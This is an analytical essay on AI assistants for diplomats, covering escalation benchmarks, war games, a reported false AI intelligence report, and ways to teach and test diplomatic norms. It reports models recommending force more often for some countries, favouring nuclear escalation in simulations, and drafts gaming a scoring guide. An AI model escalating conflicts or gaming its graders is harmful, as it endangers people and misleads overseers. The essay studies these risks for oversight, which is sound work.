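$$E = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{f_s}{n_s}$$

Here $S$ is the set of scenarios, $n_s$ is the number of country versions of scenario $s$, and $f_s$ is the number of those versions in which the model chose force. This keeps a scenario with 1,500 versions from outweighing one with 50.

CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* found that when models had two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45%. In the 2026 version, Jensen and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B were significantly more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The earlier version, which covered seven of the eight models, found no statistically significant differences between them outside the escalation scenarios.

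The advice also varied by the country receiving it. In the seven-model version, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option questions, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models gave the United States, Britain and France more escalatory advice than they gave China and Russia.

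Jensen and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain this, perhaps through what it contains about different types of government. They also checked whether the cause was simply that different countries appeared in different scenarios, but the results were much the same when they used only scenarios common to all five main countries. Another possible explanation is that a model asked what Britain *should* do draws partly on what it has read about what Britain usually does. If so, a ministry that wants to change course would get advice that reflects its past behaviour.

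When threatening force was added as a middle option, Gemini chose it most of the time, and all the models chose the strongest form of intervention less often when a milder one was available. So in the case of the three expelled diplomats, an official who asks "Should we expel three of theirs or do nothing?" may get a harsher recommendation than one who gives the assistant all seven replies in the table.

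The benchmark can't show that any model gives bad advice because, as the paper acknowledges, its scenarios have no objectively correct answers. It also tests models only in English and overrepresents powerful states. Every reply in the table of expulsions would presumably count as "no use of force", so a model could score as perfectly peaceful and still recommend expelling 30 people in response to the expulsion of three.

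The models are also old, the newest of the eight being DeepSeek V3, which came out in December 2024. When CSIS tested that model in *Hawkish AI?*, it promised to keep adding new releases, but the published comparison does not include the assistants that ministries are likely to use now. There is some reason to expect improvement, since *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found less national bias in models with stronger reasoning.

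### What games and simulations can show

*DiplomacyAgent* (Peng, Shi and colleagues) presents a system of several AI agents, modelled on a think tank, that works out a position on an international event, and uses it to study how models weigh national interests against ethical principles. This is a useful test of whether an assistant would recommend ignoring a massacre to protect a trade deal. It is less useful for retaliation, where a ministry mostly weighs one interest against another, such as looking firm against keeping its embassy open. Retaliation also has a firm legal limit that good ethics may not reveal. A model with excellent ethics might still think it fair for a government to search the embassy of a country that had searched its own, although the law forbids it.

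Promises are easier to study in the board game Diplomacy. Each game leaves a record of what players promised and then did, so betrayals are fairly easy to identify. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise. In 2025 researchers built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training, and ran experiments on persuasion and aggressive play. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately.

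It is much harder to say what a betrayal means, because the game ends. Suppose that keeping faith earns a player $R$ each round, betraying a partner earns $T$ once, and every round after the betrayal earns only $P$ because the partner never trusts the player again. If $\delta$ is the chance that another round follows, keeping faith pays when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

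With $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, honesty is a rational strategy if there is at least an even chance of another round. On the last turn of a game that chance is zero, so a model that betrays its ally then is playing well. Foreign ministries, by contrast, expect to deal with each other indefinitely, and third countries watch how they behave. A betrayal in the game is therefore weak evidence that a model would advise one in real life. A model that broke its promises despite instructions to keep them would be more worrying.

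Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another in 21 simulated crises over borders, scarce resources and regime survival. The models chose from moves ranging from diplomatic protests to full-scale nuclear war. Harici's *silicon triggers ai models favor nuclear escalation in strategic war games*, which relies on New Scientist's account, reports that the models favoured nuclear escalation and showed none of the dread that restrains people.

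Payne's ladder is closer to the ministry's problem than the other tests, because its lowest steps are diplomatic. Payne's test also used newer models than CFPD. But the models competed as rivals rather than advising an official who could reject their advice, and some scenarios threatened the regime's existence. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rates precisely. Even if a model never did something in 21 independent games, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%.

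Results from other simulations vary. Reviewing earlier work, Jensen and colleagues cite one study in which models escalated unpredictably and even used nuclear weapons, another in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation, and a third in which small changes to the prompt's wording changed the recommended action. Simulations are good at showing what a model is capable of recommending, but they are a poor guide to how often it would recommend it to a particular ministry. Before relying on an answer, an official can reword the request a few times or swap the two countries' names to see whether the recommendation changes.

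### Responding to something that never happened

All these tests give the model a true account of the crisis. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One of their sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

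*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

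CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not respond to AFP's, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). If the account is right, the second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A colleague might have questioned an odd answer in a chat window, but in the military's usual format it looked as if people had already checked it.

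Governments made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemicals for weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, and Chinese commentators still bring it up. The difference in 2026 seems to be how little work it took to produce a convincing false report.

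According to the International Law Commission's commentary on its articles, a government that takes countermeasures on its own assessment may itself be responsible for a wrongful act if that assessment is incorrect. This rule doesn't apply to expulsions, which are lawful anyway. But since a government doesn't have to give a reason, it can expel three people over something that never happened, and the other side may never get the chance to correct the mistake.

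The assistant should therefore state the facts behind a proposed response before it lists the options. For the three diplomats, it might write: "Their note of 3 May names three people and gives no reason. The claim that the three were expelled over the port contract comes from one newspaper. I have found no document that supports it." It should also label any conclusion that an AI reached, including its own, and keep these labels and any expressions of doubt when it reformats the text. An official then needs to check the two or three most important facts against the original documents.

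If those facts are still uncertain when the minister wants to act, the assistant should recommend a response the ministry can reverse. The ministry can reschedule postponed talks within a week, but expelled diplomats will probably have given up their homes and taken their children out of school before anyone finds the mistake.

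## How can unwritten norms be taught to a model?

An experienced diplomat knows that a postponed visit is easier to put right than an expulsion. Diplomats learn these unwritten norms by watching colleagues and hearing afterwards why something went wrong. A model has to learn them from text, but most of the best texts for this are secret or don't exist.

### What the public record leaves out

Finished diplomatic text is easy to find. For *Adaptive Few-shot Prompting for Machine Translation with Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), researchers collected 5,528 pairs of Chinese and English sentences from the Chinese foreign ministry's press conferences. Such texts show what a government was willing to say in public, but not what officials cut from the drafts.

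*Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism* (Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard, 2025) points out that the public sees the final text of a Security Council resolution and the names of its sponsors, but not the redrafts that would explain why particular terms survived. A model trained on thousands of these final texts can learn that "takes note of" often precedes "the report of the Secretary-General", but not that one delegation wanted "welcomes" and gave it up in return for a change to paragraph 9.

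Some final texts may also be missing. The watchdog group CREW (2026) and the legal publication Lawfare have sued the State Department, alleging that it fails to publish international agreements as the law requires. On 31 August 2026 the court largely rejected the government's motion to dismiss the case.

Models trained on this record seem to be better at learning how diplomats sound than which words they have to use. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025), the best two models on UNBench's statement-writing task scored 0.623 for similarity in meaning to the real statement, but every model did poorly on ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases. This is only weak evidence, because ROUGE also penalises good statements that use different words, and the models are nearly two years old.

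A few public records show an argument developing. *TradeVerse* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) reconstructs the minutes of 1,170 meetings at the World Trade Organization, where governments challenge one another's trade measures, sometimes for years. In one task, a model reads the earlier rounds and writes the responding country's last statement. This could teach a model how positions shift, though delegates choose what to say in a minuted meeting and leave out their governments' instructions.

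Cafiero and colleagues want international bodies to publish successive drafts with the changes marked, normally within 6 to 12 months of the end of talks. That would help, but the marks wouldn't show why the text changed, and delegates who expect publication may do more of their bargaining by phone. A ministry already has its own drafts, so it needn't wait. It can ask whoever clears a text to add a short reason for each important change, such as "capital objects to recommendation 7".

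### Instructions and precedents

The easiest method is to tell the model what to do. A ministry can put its style guide, its scale of verbs and its approved names into the system prompt, and anyone can later read the instructions. This works well for rules that fit in a sentence, such as "Answer a note verbale in the third person," but less well for norms that depend on circumstances, such as how warmly to write to a government when relations with it are slowly improving.

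Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, note that users may not be aware of all their preferences. For example, a protocol officer who would immediately notice a wrong form of address may never think to state the rule.

Ordinary software enforces some rules better than a model does. Harvard's Belfer Center distinguishes symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules, from machine learning, which finds patterns in data. Software that enforces a list of approved names is symbolic, but it can't detect whether a compliment is too warm.

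In retrieval, software searches an archive for relevant texts and adds them to the prompt before the model writes. It suits precedents because a new resolution becomes available as soon as somebody files it. But a search for "water security" may return an adopted resolution, a rejected draft and a proposal that the ministry has since abandoned, all in the same official style. Each text needs a label showing its date, who proposed it, whether the other side accepted it and whether something newer has replaced it. Without these labels, the assistant may present a rejected sentence as agreed language.

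*Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), the nearest published example, uses 287 contract revisions labelled acceptable and 143 labelled unacceptable. The paper says the ideal dataset would include every intermediate revision and the reason for each change, which the diplomatic record also lacks. A label can stop an assistant from reusing a bad clause, but without the reason, the assistant may write a new clause with the same fault.

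DiploFoundation, a training organisation founded by Switzerland and Malta, has published more than most about its system, DiploAI. Its *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council* explains that DiploAI combines retrieval with a knowledge graph, which maps how statements and topics relate. Security Council experts helped identify over 400 topics in a UN policy paper, and the developers revised the question-and-answer module about ten times using the experts' feedback. A Plus for Peace, a Swiss website about the country's work on the Council, adds that the training material included transcripts of roughly 20 meetings.

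This is a sensible way to teach a system what Council members care about. But the system's transcripts are of public debates, so they include the speeches but not the bargaining over the resolution.

### Learning from corrections

When an official edits and clears an assistant's draft, the ministry gets training data without extra work, in the form of the draft and the cleared version. Misra and colleagues describe three ways to fine-tune a model on such pairs. Developers can train it to imitate the cleared version, or to prefer the cleared version to the draft, which makes more sense if the official improved the draft but left it far from ideal. They can also measure how much the official changed and train the model to write drafts that need fewer changes. In tests with simulated users, combining the methods worked better than any one alone.

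The third method could fail badly in diplomacy. Changing "welcomes" to "takes note of" counts as three word edits, while rearranging the closing courtesies might count as forty. A model trained to minimise edits would therefore learn mostly to get the courtesies right. A ministry that uses this method should weight a changed verb, number or article in an operative paragraph far more heavily than its length suggests.

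Corrections can also teach a model to make things up. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied AI-drafted medical notes from 30,000 patient encounters. They estimate that clinicians added information the model could not have known, such as a recent test result, to more than 45% of the notes. A model trained to imitate the edited notes may learn to invent plausible test results.

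Jeong and colleagues had three small models summarise 5,821 hospital stays, then used GPT-5.5 to simulate a clinician's edits. Training on all the edits brought the summaries closer to what clinicians write but added unsupported claims. When the researchers first removed the edits that relied on outside information or personal style, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the records. The edits were simulated, and nurse practitioners checked only a small sample, but an embassy could face the same problem if it trained a model on diplomats' edits.

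An ambassador may change "welcomes" to "takes note of" in a draft because of a phone call from the capital. A model that sees only the draft and the edited version might learn to weaken every verb. The ministry could leave the pair out of the training data, as Jeong and colleagues would. It could also add the capital's instruction to the model's input, which is probably better, because the model then learns to follow an instruction instead of guessing one. There is no reason to teach a model used by every mission one ambassador's personal preferences, such as a dislike of semicolons.

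A cleared text can also contain mistakes that nobody bothered to remove. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes an assistant that wrongly assumes a user wants a question-and-answer format. The user, who wants a text for young children, simplifies the language but keeps the format. Cleared notes may preserve an assistant's habits in the same way, and training on them would reinforce those habits. The training set should therefore include some texts that diplomats wrote without an assistant.

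Two foreign ministries have announced plans of this kind. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs began a three-year project in 2025 and promised to involve senior and former diplomats, according to its *Full-Scale Launch of “AI in Diplomacy”* (2025). The contractor, LG CNS, plans to train several models on the ministry's internal data, according to Financial News' *LG CNS, Ministry of Foreign Affairs AI Platform Construction* (2025). The first pilot services were running by March 2026, and the second phase will add agents and extend the system to missions in Asia, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Holds Kick-off Meeting for Phase 2* (2026).

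France's DiploIA has translated and transcribed for diplomats since May 2025. Slator's *French Government Quietly Deploys a Language AI Tool for 13K Diplomats* reports that the ministry eventually wants the tool to handle "diplomatic language" and expects this to take several months of training with diplomats' feedback. That timeline sounds realistic, given how much sorting the medical edits needed.

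### Sixty raters against forty

Diplomats can often recognise the better of two drafts without being able to explain why. Comparisons make use of this. In an example from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), experts ranked three versions of a paragraph and put the unedited draft last, below even a randomly chosen edit. Developers collect many such judgments and fit a reward model, a program that gives each text a score. The usual formula is

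$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score, or reward. If two texts have equal rewards, the formula predicts an even split. The developers then train the assistant to write texts with high rewards.

Suppose 100 diplomats compare two ways of refusing a date for talks. The direct version is "The Ministry cannot accept the proposed date." The indirect one is "The Ministry would find the proposed date difficult." If 60 prefer the direct version, the reward model learns a difference in reward of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. It would learn the same difference if all 100 leaned slightly towards the direct version, so the difference doesn't show that 40 diplomats disagreed.

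An assistant that always chooses the text with the highest reward will write the direct version every time, and it would do the same if the split were 51 to 49. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal assistant produces text $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability. If the original wrote both versions equally often, the new one writes the direct version 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 88% with $\beta = 0.2$ and 98% with $\beta = 0.1$. With the weakest of these penalties, the 40 diplomats who prefer indirect wording would get it about one time in fifty.

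Copying the 60–40 split isn't a good solution either, since the assistant would then choose between a direct refusal and a gentle one more or less at random. It needs to know who is writing and to whom. Suppose 60 of the diplomats belong to one service, where 90% prefer the direct version, and 40 belong to another, where only 15% do. Overall, 60 of the 100 diplomats still prefer the direct version.

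| Raters | Prefer direct | Reward for direct minus indirect | What the optimised assistant writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both services together | 60% | +0.41 | Direct |
| First service | 90% | +2.20 | Direct |
| Second service | 15% | −1.73 | Indirect |

A single style satisfies 60 of the 100. If the reward depends on the service as well as the text, the assistant can satisfy 54 in the first service and 34 in the second, for a total of 88.

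The setting may affect a diplomat's preference more than the service does. The same diplomat might want the direct version in a cable home and the indirect one in a note to a neighbour, so the rating form should record the type of document, the recipient and the state of relations. But a ministry that divides a few hundred comparisons among fifty settings will have too few for each. The other 12 diplomats disagree with their own colleagues, and in cases like theirs the assistant can offer both versions.

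### Divided raters and foreign manners

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), tried to keep disagreements among raters visible by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each text instead of a single one. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that raters may be applying different standards.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write statements for groups of people who disagreed about political questions. Their reward model predicted how each member would rate a statement and combined the predictions. More than 65% of the time, people preferred the model's statements to the best opinion a human had written. When the researchers secretly left out some members' views, those members were more likely to object.

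The participants weren't diplomats and had no governments to answer to. Still, predicting each person's reaction separately lets a ministry choose how to combine the predictions. A sentence that 60 people like and 40 find insulting can have a high average score. Maximising the lowest score makes more sense for a text that every delegation has to accept.

Models can also learn the manners of a particular culture. Under *taarof*, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, a taxi driver may refuse the fare, and the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (2025) built 450 scenarios from 150 written by hand and fine-tuned a small Llama model on 532 labelled responses. It kept all variants of a scenario in either the training set or the test set, so that the test wouldn't repeat the training. Both imitation and preference training brought the model closer to Persian expectations,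 and preference training helped about twice as much as imitation. A few hundred good examples may be enough to teach a model one well-defined custom, which is encouraging for small ministries.

Applying a custom like *taarof* to everyone from Iran would be a mistake. If an Iranian official refuses to admit inspectors, an assistant that treats the refusal as *taarof* will advise the user to insist, which may start a quarrel. Iranian embassies also send notes verbales in the same form as other countries' embassies. An assistant should give more weight to the type of document and the counterpart's past behavior than to nationality.

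### Principles and scoring guides

Developers can also train a model on written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own drafts using these principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model can also judge pairs of drafts by the same principles, so people need to label far fewer pairs. The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution for Claude already affect what an assistant will draft, but the constitution mostly explains reasons instead of laying down rigid rules.

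A model that learns the reason for a norm can apply it to cases that nobody foresaw. The principle "Leave the other government a way to change its mind without admitting defeat" could improve a protest note, a press line and a seating plan, even if the training examples included none of them. But the model interprets a principle through what it has already learned. "Be courteous" might lead it to write "happy to support" again, and courtesy can conflict with clarity in a protest. Each principle needs worked examples, including a few in which another principle outweighs it.

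In reinforcement learning against a scoring guide, a second model marks each draft against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. This is useful when diplomats can say what a good text contains, but the result depends heavily on how the marks are combined. Suppose a guide has ten equally weighted criteria, and one is that the draft keeps the original commitment. A faithful but stiff draft that fails three style criteria scores 7, while a graceful draft that fails only the commitment criterion, by changing "takes note of" to "welcomes", scores 9, so training will favour the graceful draft.

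The worst-defect rule that Narayanan and Singh used for contracts avoids this. A model may still find weaknesses in the marking. If the marker rewards phrases that sound diplomatic, the drafts will fill with them. Diplomats should therefore regularly read some of the highest-scoring drafts without seeing the scores.

Most ministries would do well to start with instructions and retrieval, and to fine-tune a model only for habits of tone they can't put into words. Training a rule into the model makes less sense the more often that rule changes.

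### The order to write "super intelligence"

A recent American order is an example of a rule that may not last. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would from now on call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The same day, staff in the State Department bureau that handles the UN received an email instructing them to change the term "in our documents and positions", according to *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026). American representatives used "SI" at a Security Council meeting on AI the next day, according to Digi.no's *Amerikanske diplomater har fått ordre om å si SI*.

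An executive order then extended the term "super intelligence" to every federal agency. In October, a State Department cable applied it to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but kept the old wording in legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*.

These exceptions make a simple search-and-replace unsafe. The table shows how an assistant might apply the order, though the last two rows go beyond the cable's reported terms.

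| Text | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New speech by a US ambassador | Super Intelligence | The order covers speeches |
| Reference to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act | Artificial Intelligence | It is the name of a law |
| Quotation from a 2023 cable | Artificial intelligence | It is a historical record |
| US amendment to a draft UN resolution | Super Intelligence, with a warning | It may reopen agreed language |
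| Another government's reply to a US note | That government's own term | The order binds only US agencies |

A line in the system prompt can handle this, and a later administration could delete it. Fine-tuning would be a poor choice, because the habit could survive a change of policy. Even within the United States, assistants now need opposite instructions. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". The State Department isn't consistent either. Its page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, mentions "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

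The new term also already had a meaning, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The executive order instead defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law calls artificial intelligence, so it includes ordinary software. An American offer to bring Super Intelligence into schools could alarm a foreign reader who doesn't know this. A literal Norwegian translation, *superintelligens*, makes the problem worse because it loses even the unusual spelling. An assistant that translates such an offer should explain the American definition when the term first appears.

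Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", so a third country's ministry might also worry that its usual wording will look like a political statement. The ministry has to choose the term itself, and its assistant shouldn't copy whichever one the last incoming note used.

### Whose conventions should an assistant follow?

An assistant should arguably follow the ministry that uses it, because the ministry speaks for a government and has to answer for the text. Stokes argues in Ambassador at Large that ministries without their own diplomatic AI will depend on models full of the assumptions of the US technology industry and "Western" think tanks. A developer in California has no mandate to decide how bluntly Kenya should refuse a request. By the same reasoning, an assistant should write "super intelligence" for an American official who has orders to use the term, even if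 the developer considers it misleading. The assistant can still warn the official how foreign readers may understand it.

The case for a common minimum standard that no ministry may lower is that many conventions protect people outside the ministry. A government can decide on its own to rename a technology, but it can't cancel the inviolability of another state's embassy or release itself from a promise of confidentiality. The people a breach would harm never see the ministry's system prompt, so they can't object to it. Every ministry also benefits from the standard, because an assistant that would help it forge a diplomatic note would do the same for other ministries.

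A company that writes the minimum rules could easily mistake its own manners for universal ones, so it should keep them few and take as many as possible from rules that states have already accepted, such as the Vienna Convention. They might require respect for immunity and inviolability, and prohibit forging documents, making false statements of fact to another government, and hiding the assistant's actions from the ministry's own auditors. The ministry would still decide on tone, titles, disputed names and deliberate vagueness. A useful test for including a rule is whether it mainly protects somebody other than the ministry.

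Enforcing a minimum standard of conduct is a harder problem. A developer that hosts its own model can refuse to lower the standard, as Anthropic does when it lets businesses adjust Claude but not turn it against its users. A ministry that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can retrain it to ignore the standard without the developer knowing. Compliance would then depend on the ministry's interest in reciprocity, much as compliance with the Vienna Convention does. The standard would still have some value, because few officials can retrain a model, and an official whose assistant refuses to forge a diplomatic note has to find a colleague willing to do it.

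### What to leave to permissions

Training makes unwanted behaviour less likely but can't rule it out. At the State Department's 2023 volume, a model that sent one message in a thousand without authority would send about six unauthorised cables a day. Sending, signing and publishing should therefore require software permissions that don't depend on how the model behaves.

| Action | May the assistant do it alone? | Who decides |
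|---|---|---|
| Draft a note | Yes | The official who asked for it |
| Acknowledge receipt in a fixed form | Yes | An officer who has approved the form |
| Send a note verbale | No | An officer authorised by the head of mission |
| Publish a statement | No | The spokesperson's office |
| Sign an agreement | No | A person with authority under treaty law |
| Add documents to the training set | No | The security and records staff |

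The law gives states some protection against unauthorized treaty signatures that it doesn't give against mistaken diplomatic notes. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can sign for their states, while most other people need a document called full powers. If someone signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

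The officer who clears a text should approve its exact wording, and the software should cancel the approval if anything changes afterwards, even a comma. In eTrade for all's *Will AI take over diplomatic reporting*, Ambassador Bhatia wants "diplomats in the loop" to check for mistranslations, double meanings and the implications of certain phrases. This describes the job better than "human oversight", which could mean clicking a button. Tuoi Tre News reports that Vietnam's foreign ministry also leaves final decisions on major political, legal and strategic questions to people. Those people will need to know what the assistant contributed, and Cafiero and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts, outputs and an audit log.

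Permissions should also govern what the assistant can reveal. Financial News reports that the South Korean system will filter its answers according to each user's access rights and track what each user views. This filtering is hard to combine with the plan to train models on internal data, because software that withholds a document from a user without clearance can't reliably withhold facts the model learned from it in training. It is safer to fine-tune the model only on texts that every user may read, and to keep everything else in an archive that checks a user's rights before each search.

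## How can we test whether a model grasps the norms?

An officer who approves an assistant's drafts can't read every word of every note equally carefully, so it helps to know which conventions the assistant tends to break. Asking the assistant about the conventions is quick but tells the officer little. Most current models can probably explain that "takes note of" is neutral, but the same model may still change it to "welcomes" when asked for a livelier paragraph.

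### Stating, applying and noticing

A model may be able to state a norm, apply it when a question points to it, or notice that it matters when nobody has mentioned it. A ministry can test all three abilities on the same norm.

| Norm | Stating it | Applying it when asked | Noticing it unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Takes note of" is neutral | "Does 'takes note of' signal approval?" | "Our capital hasn't approved this report. Which verb should we use?" | "Improve the style of this paragraph." |
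| A waiver of immunity must be express | "How does a state waive immunity?" | "Does this email waive the attaché's immunity?" | "Shorten this note." (The note is a waiver limited to one accident.) |
| Nobody cites a non-paper as a government's position | "What is a non-paper?" | "May we quote this non-paper in a speech?" | "Summarise these five documents for the press office." (One is a non-paper.) |

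When a model breaches a norm inadvertently, it has failed to notice that the norm applies. The official using the model hasn't asked about the issue, such as a problem with a verb or a waiver, usually because the official hasn't noticed it either. A test whose questions name the norm can't detect this kind of failure, however hard the questions are.

Comparing the three results also suggests what to fix. If the model can't state the rule, the ministry can add it to the system prompt. If it states the rule but misapplies it, worked examples should help. If it can state and apply the rule but still misses the problem in routine work, repeating the rule may not help much, and a separate check, such as a script that flags changed verbs, is more likely to work.

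The closest published evidence that a model can have some of these abilities without the others comes from human rights law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) splits legal reasoning into identifying the issue, recalling the rule, applying it and proposing remedies. Its pilot covers only the right to water. In one scenario, residents of a settlement in an invented state rely on a few standpipes that are often dry, while the government favours industrial projects.

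GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 picked the right treaty provision 72% to 77% of the time. They identified the type of failure 47% to 54% of the time on one version of the question and 60% to 71% on another. But the wording of these questions reveals that something has gone wrong, so answering them is closer to applying a norm than to noticing one. Some of the gap in scores may come from the quality of the questions, since human rights experts passed 91% of the questions about provisions but only 73% of those about failures.

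### What Security Council votes can show

Few researchers have tested AI on diplomatic work. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, and found 12 relevant papers. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* introduces UNBench, which is probably the largest public test of diplomatic tasks and is built from Security Council drafts, votes and speeches from 1994 to 2024.

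| UNBench task | What the model does | Material | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author | Picks the country that jointly wrote a draft | 1,300 drafts | 73% with two candidates, 46% with five |
| Vote | Votes for, against or abstains as a named member | 17,430 votes | 0.68 balanced accuracy |
| Adoption | Predicts whether the draft passes | 1,978 drafts | 0.82 balanced accuracy |
| Statement | Writes a member's speech about the vote | 7,394 speeches | 0.20 for shared wording, 0.62 for similar meaning |

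Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on each possible outcome, so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones. This matters because the voting data contain only 16 votes against and 391 abstentions. A model that always voted yes would be right about 98% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be one third. (The paper's main table swaps the vote and adoption scores. The appendix has them in the order that fits a three-way vote.)

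GPT-4o was well above that floor in 2024, but we can't infer much from those scores about the assistants ministries use today. The scoring has more lasting weaknesses. UNBench scores the speeches with ROUGE, which rewards shared wording and has the same weakness as BLEU has for translations. Suppose a delegate said, "We abstained because the draft does not name the party responsible." The simplest version of ROUGE scores these two alternatives as follows.

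| Model's sentence | ROUGE score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "We abstained because the draft does name the party responsible." | 0.95 | Reversed |
| "The text is silent about who is to blame, so we chose to abstain." | 0.16 | Preserved |

Scores based on similarity of meaning handle paraphrase better, but they may still rate two sentences that differ only by "not" as nearly identical. The researchers propose adding expert reviewers and an AI judge in future versions.

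A separate benchmark, UNSC-Bench, tested 26 models on 469 resolutions in four languages. When the models weren't assigned a country, they voted yes too often. One plausible reason is that most resolutions have aims that sound good, such as peace or relief for civilians, and models trained to be agreeable see little to object to. Governments tend to object to who pays, who commands and what precedent the text sets. An assistant that doesn't know whom it represents therefore leans toward yes, and the same tendency may lead it to answer a candidature note with "happy to support".

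Predicting votes requires knowledge of governments' positions, which is useful for planning, but it doesn't test whether a model understands the negotiation over wording that comes before the vote. A model could predict all 15 votes on a resolution without identifying that one member voted yes only because "condemns" had been changed to "expresses concern". Vote prediction also doesn't test whether a model is courteous, uses titles correctly or keeps confidences. And every UNBench task specifies exactly what the model has to judge, so none of them tests whether it would notice an issue unprompted.

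### Asking the same question in Chinese

Testing an assistant only in English can miss large differences in how it answers in other languages. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers into one language, removed the labels and had nine people choose the answer that was more favourable to China's government. The raters chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance, so the translation probably didn't cause the difference.

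Waight and colleagues trace the effect to training data. In a large open collection of Chinese web text, 1.64% of documents closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share reached 24% among documents mentioning certain leaders and institutions. After the researchers trained a small Llama model further on 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Across 37 countries, commercial models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its country's language when the press there was less free. Companies don't publish their training data, so this explanation is a well-supported inference for commercial models.

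The Nature audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main ones and found that every current model tested was still more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found a shift in the same direction in all 11 models, wherever their developers were based.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found framing that matched the Chinese state's position in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones. The models refused slightly less often in Chinese, so a test that only counts refusals would miss the difference in framing and make them look more open in Chinese.

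These studies measured opinions about governments and leaders, and nobody seems to have tested whether operative verbs or forms of address also shift with the language of the request. A ministry can easily check by giving the assistant each test item, along with some control items on neutral subjects, in every language its staff use. It can then translate the answers into one language and have people compare them without knowing which language each came from. If the answers differ, two officers at the same embassy could get different advice about the same protest note. A difference doesn't prove that the Chinese answer is wrong, because English training data has slants of its own.

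### A test a ministry could run

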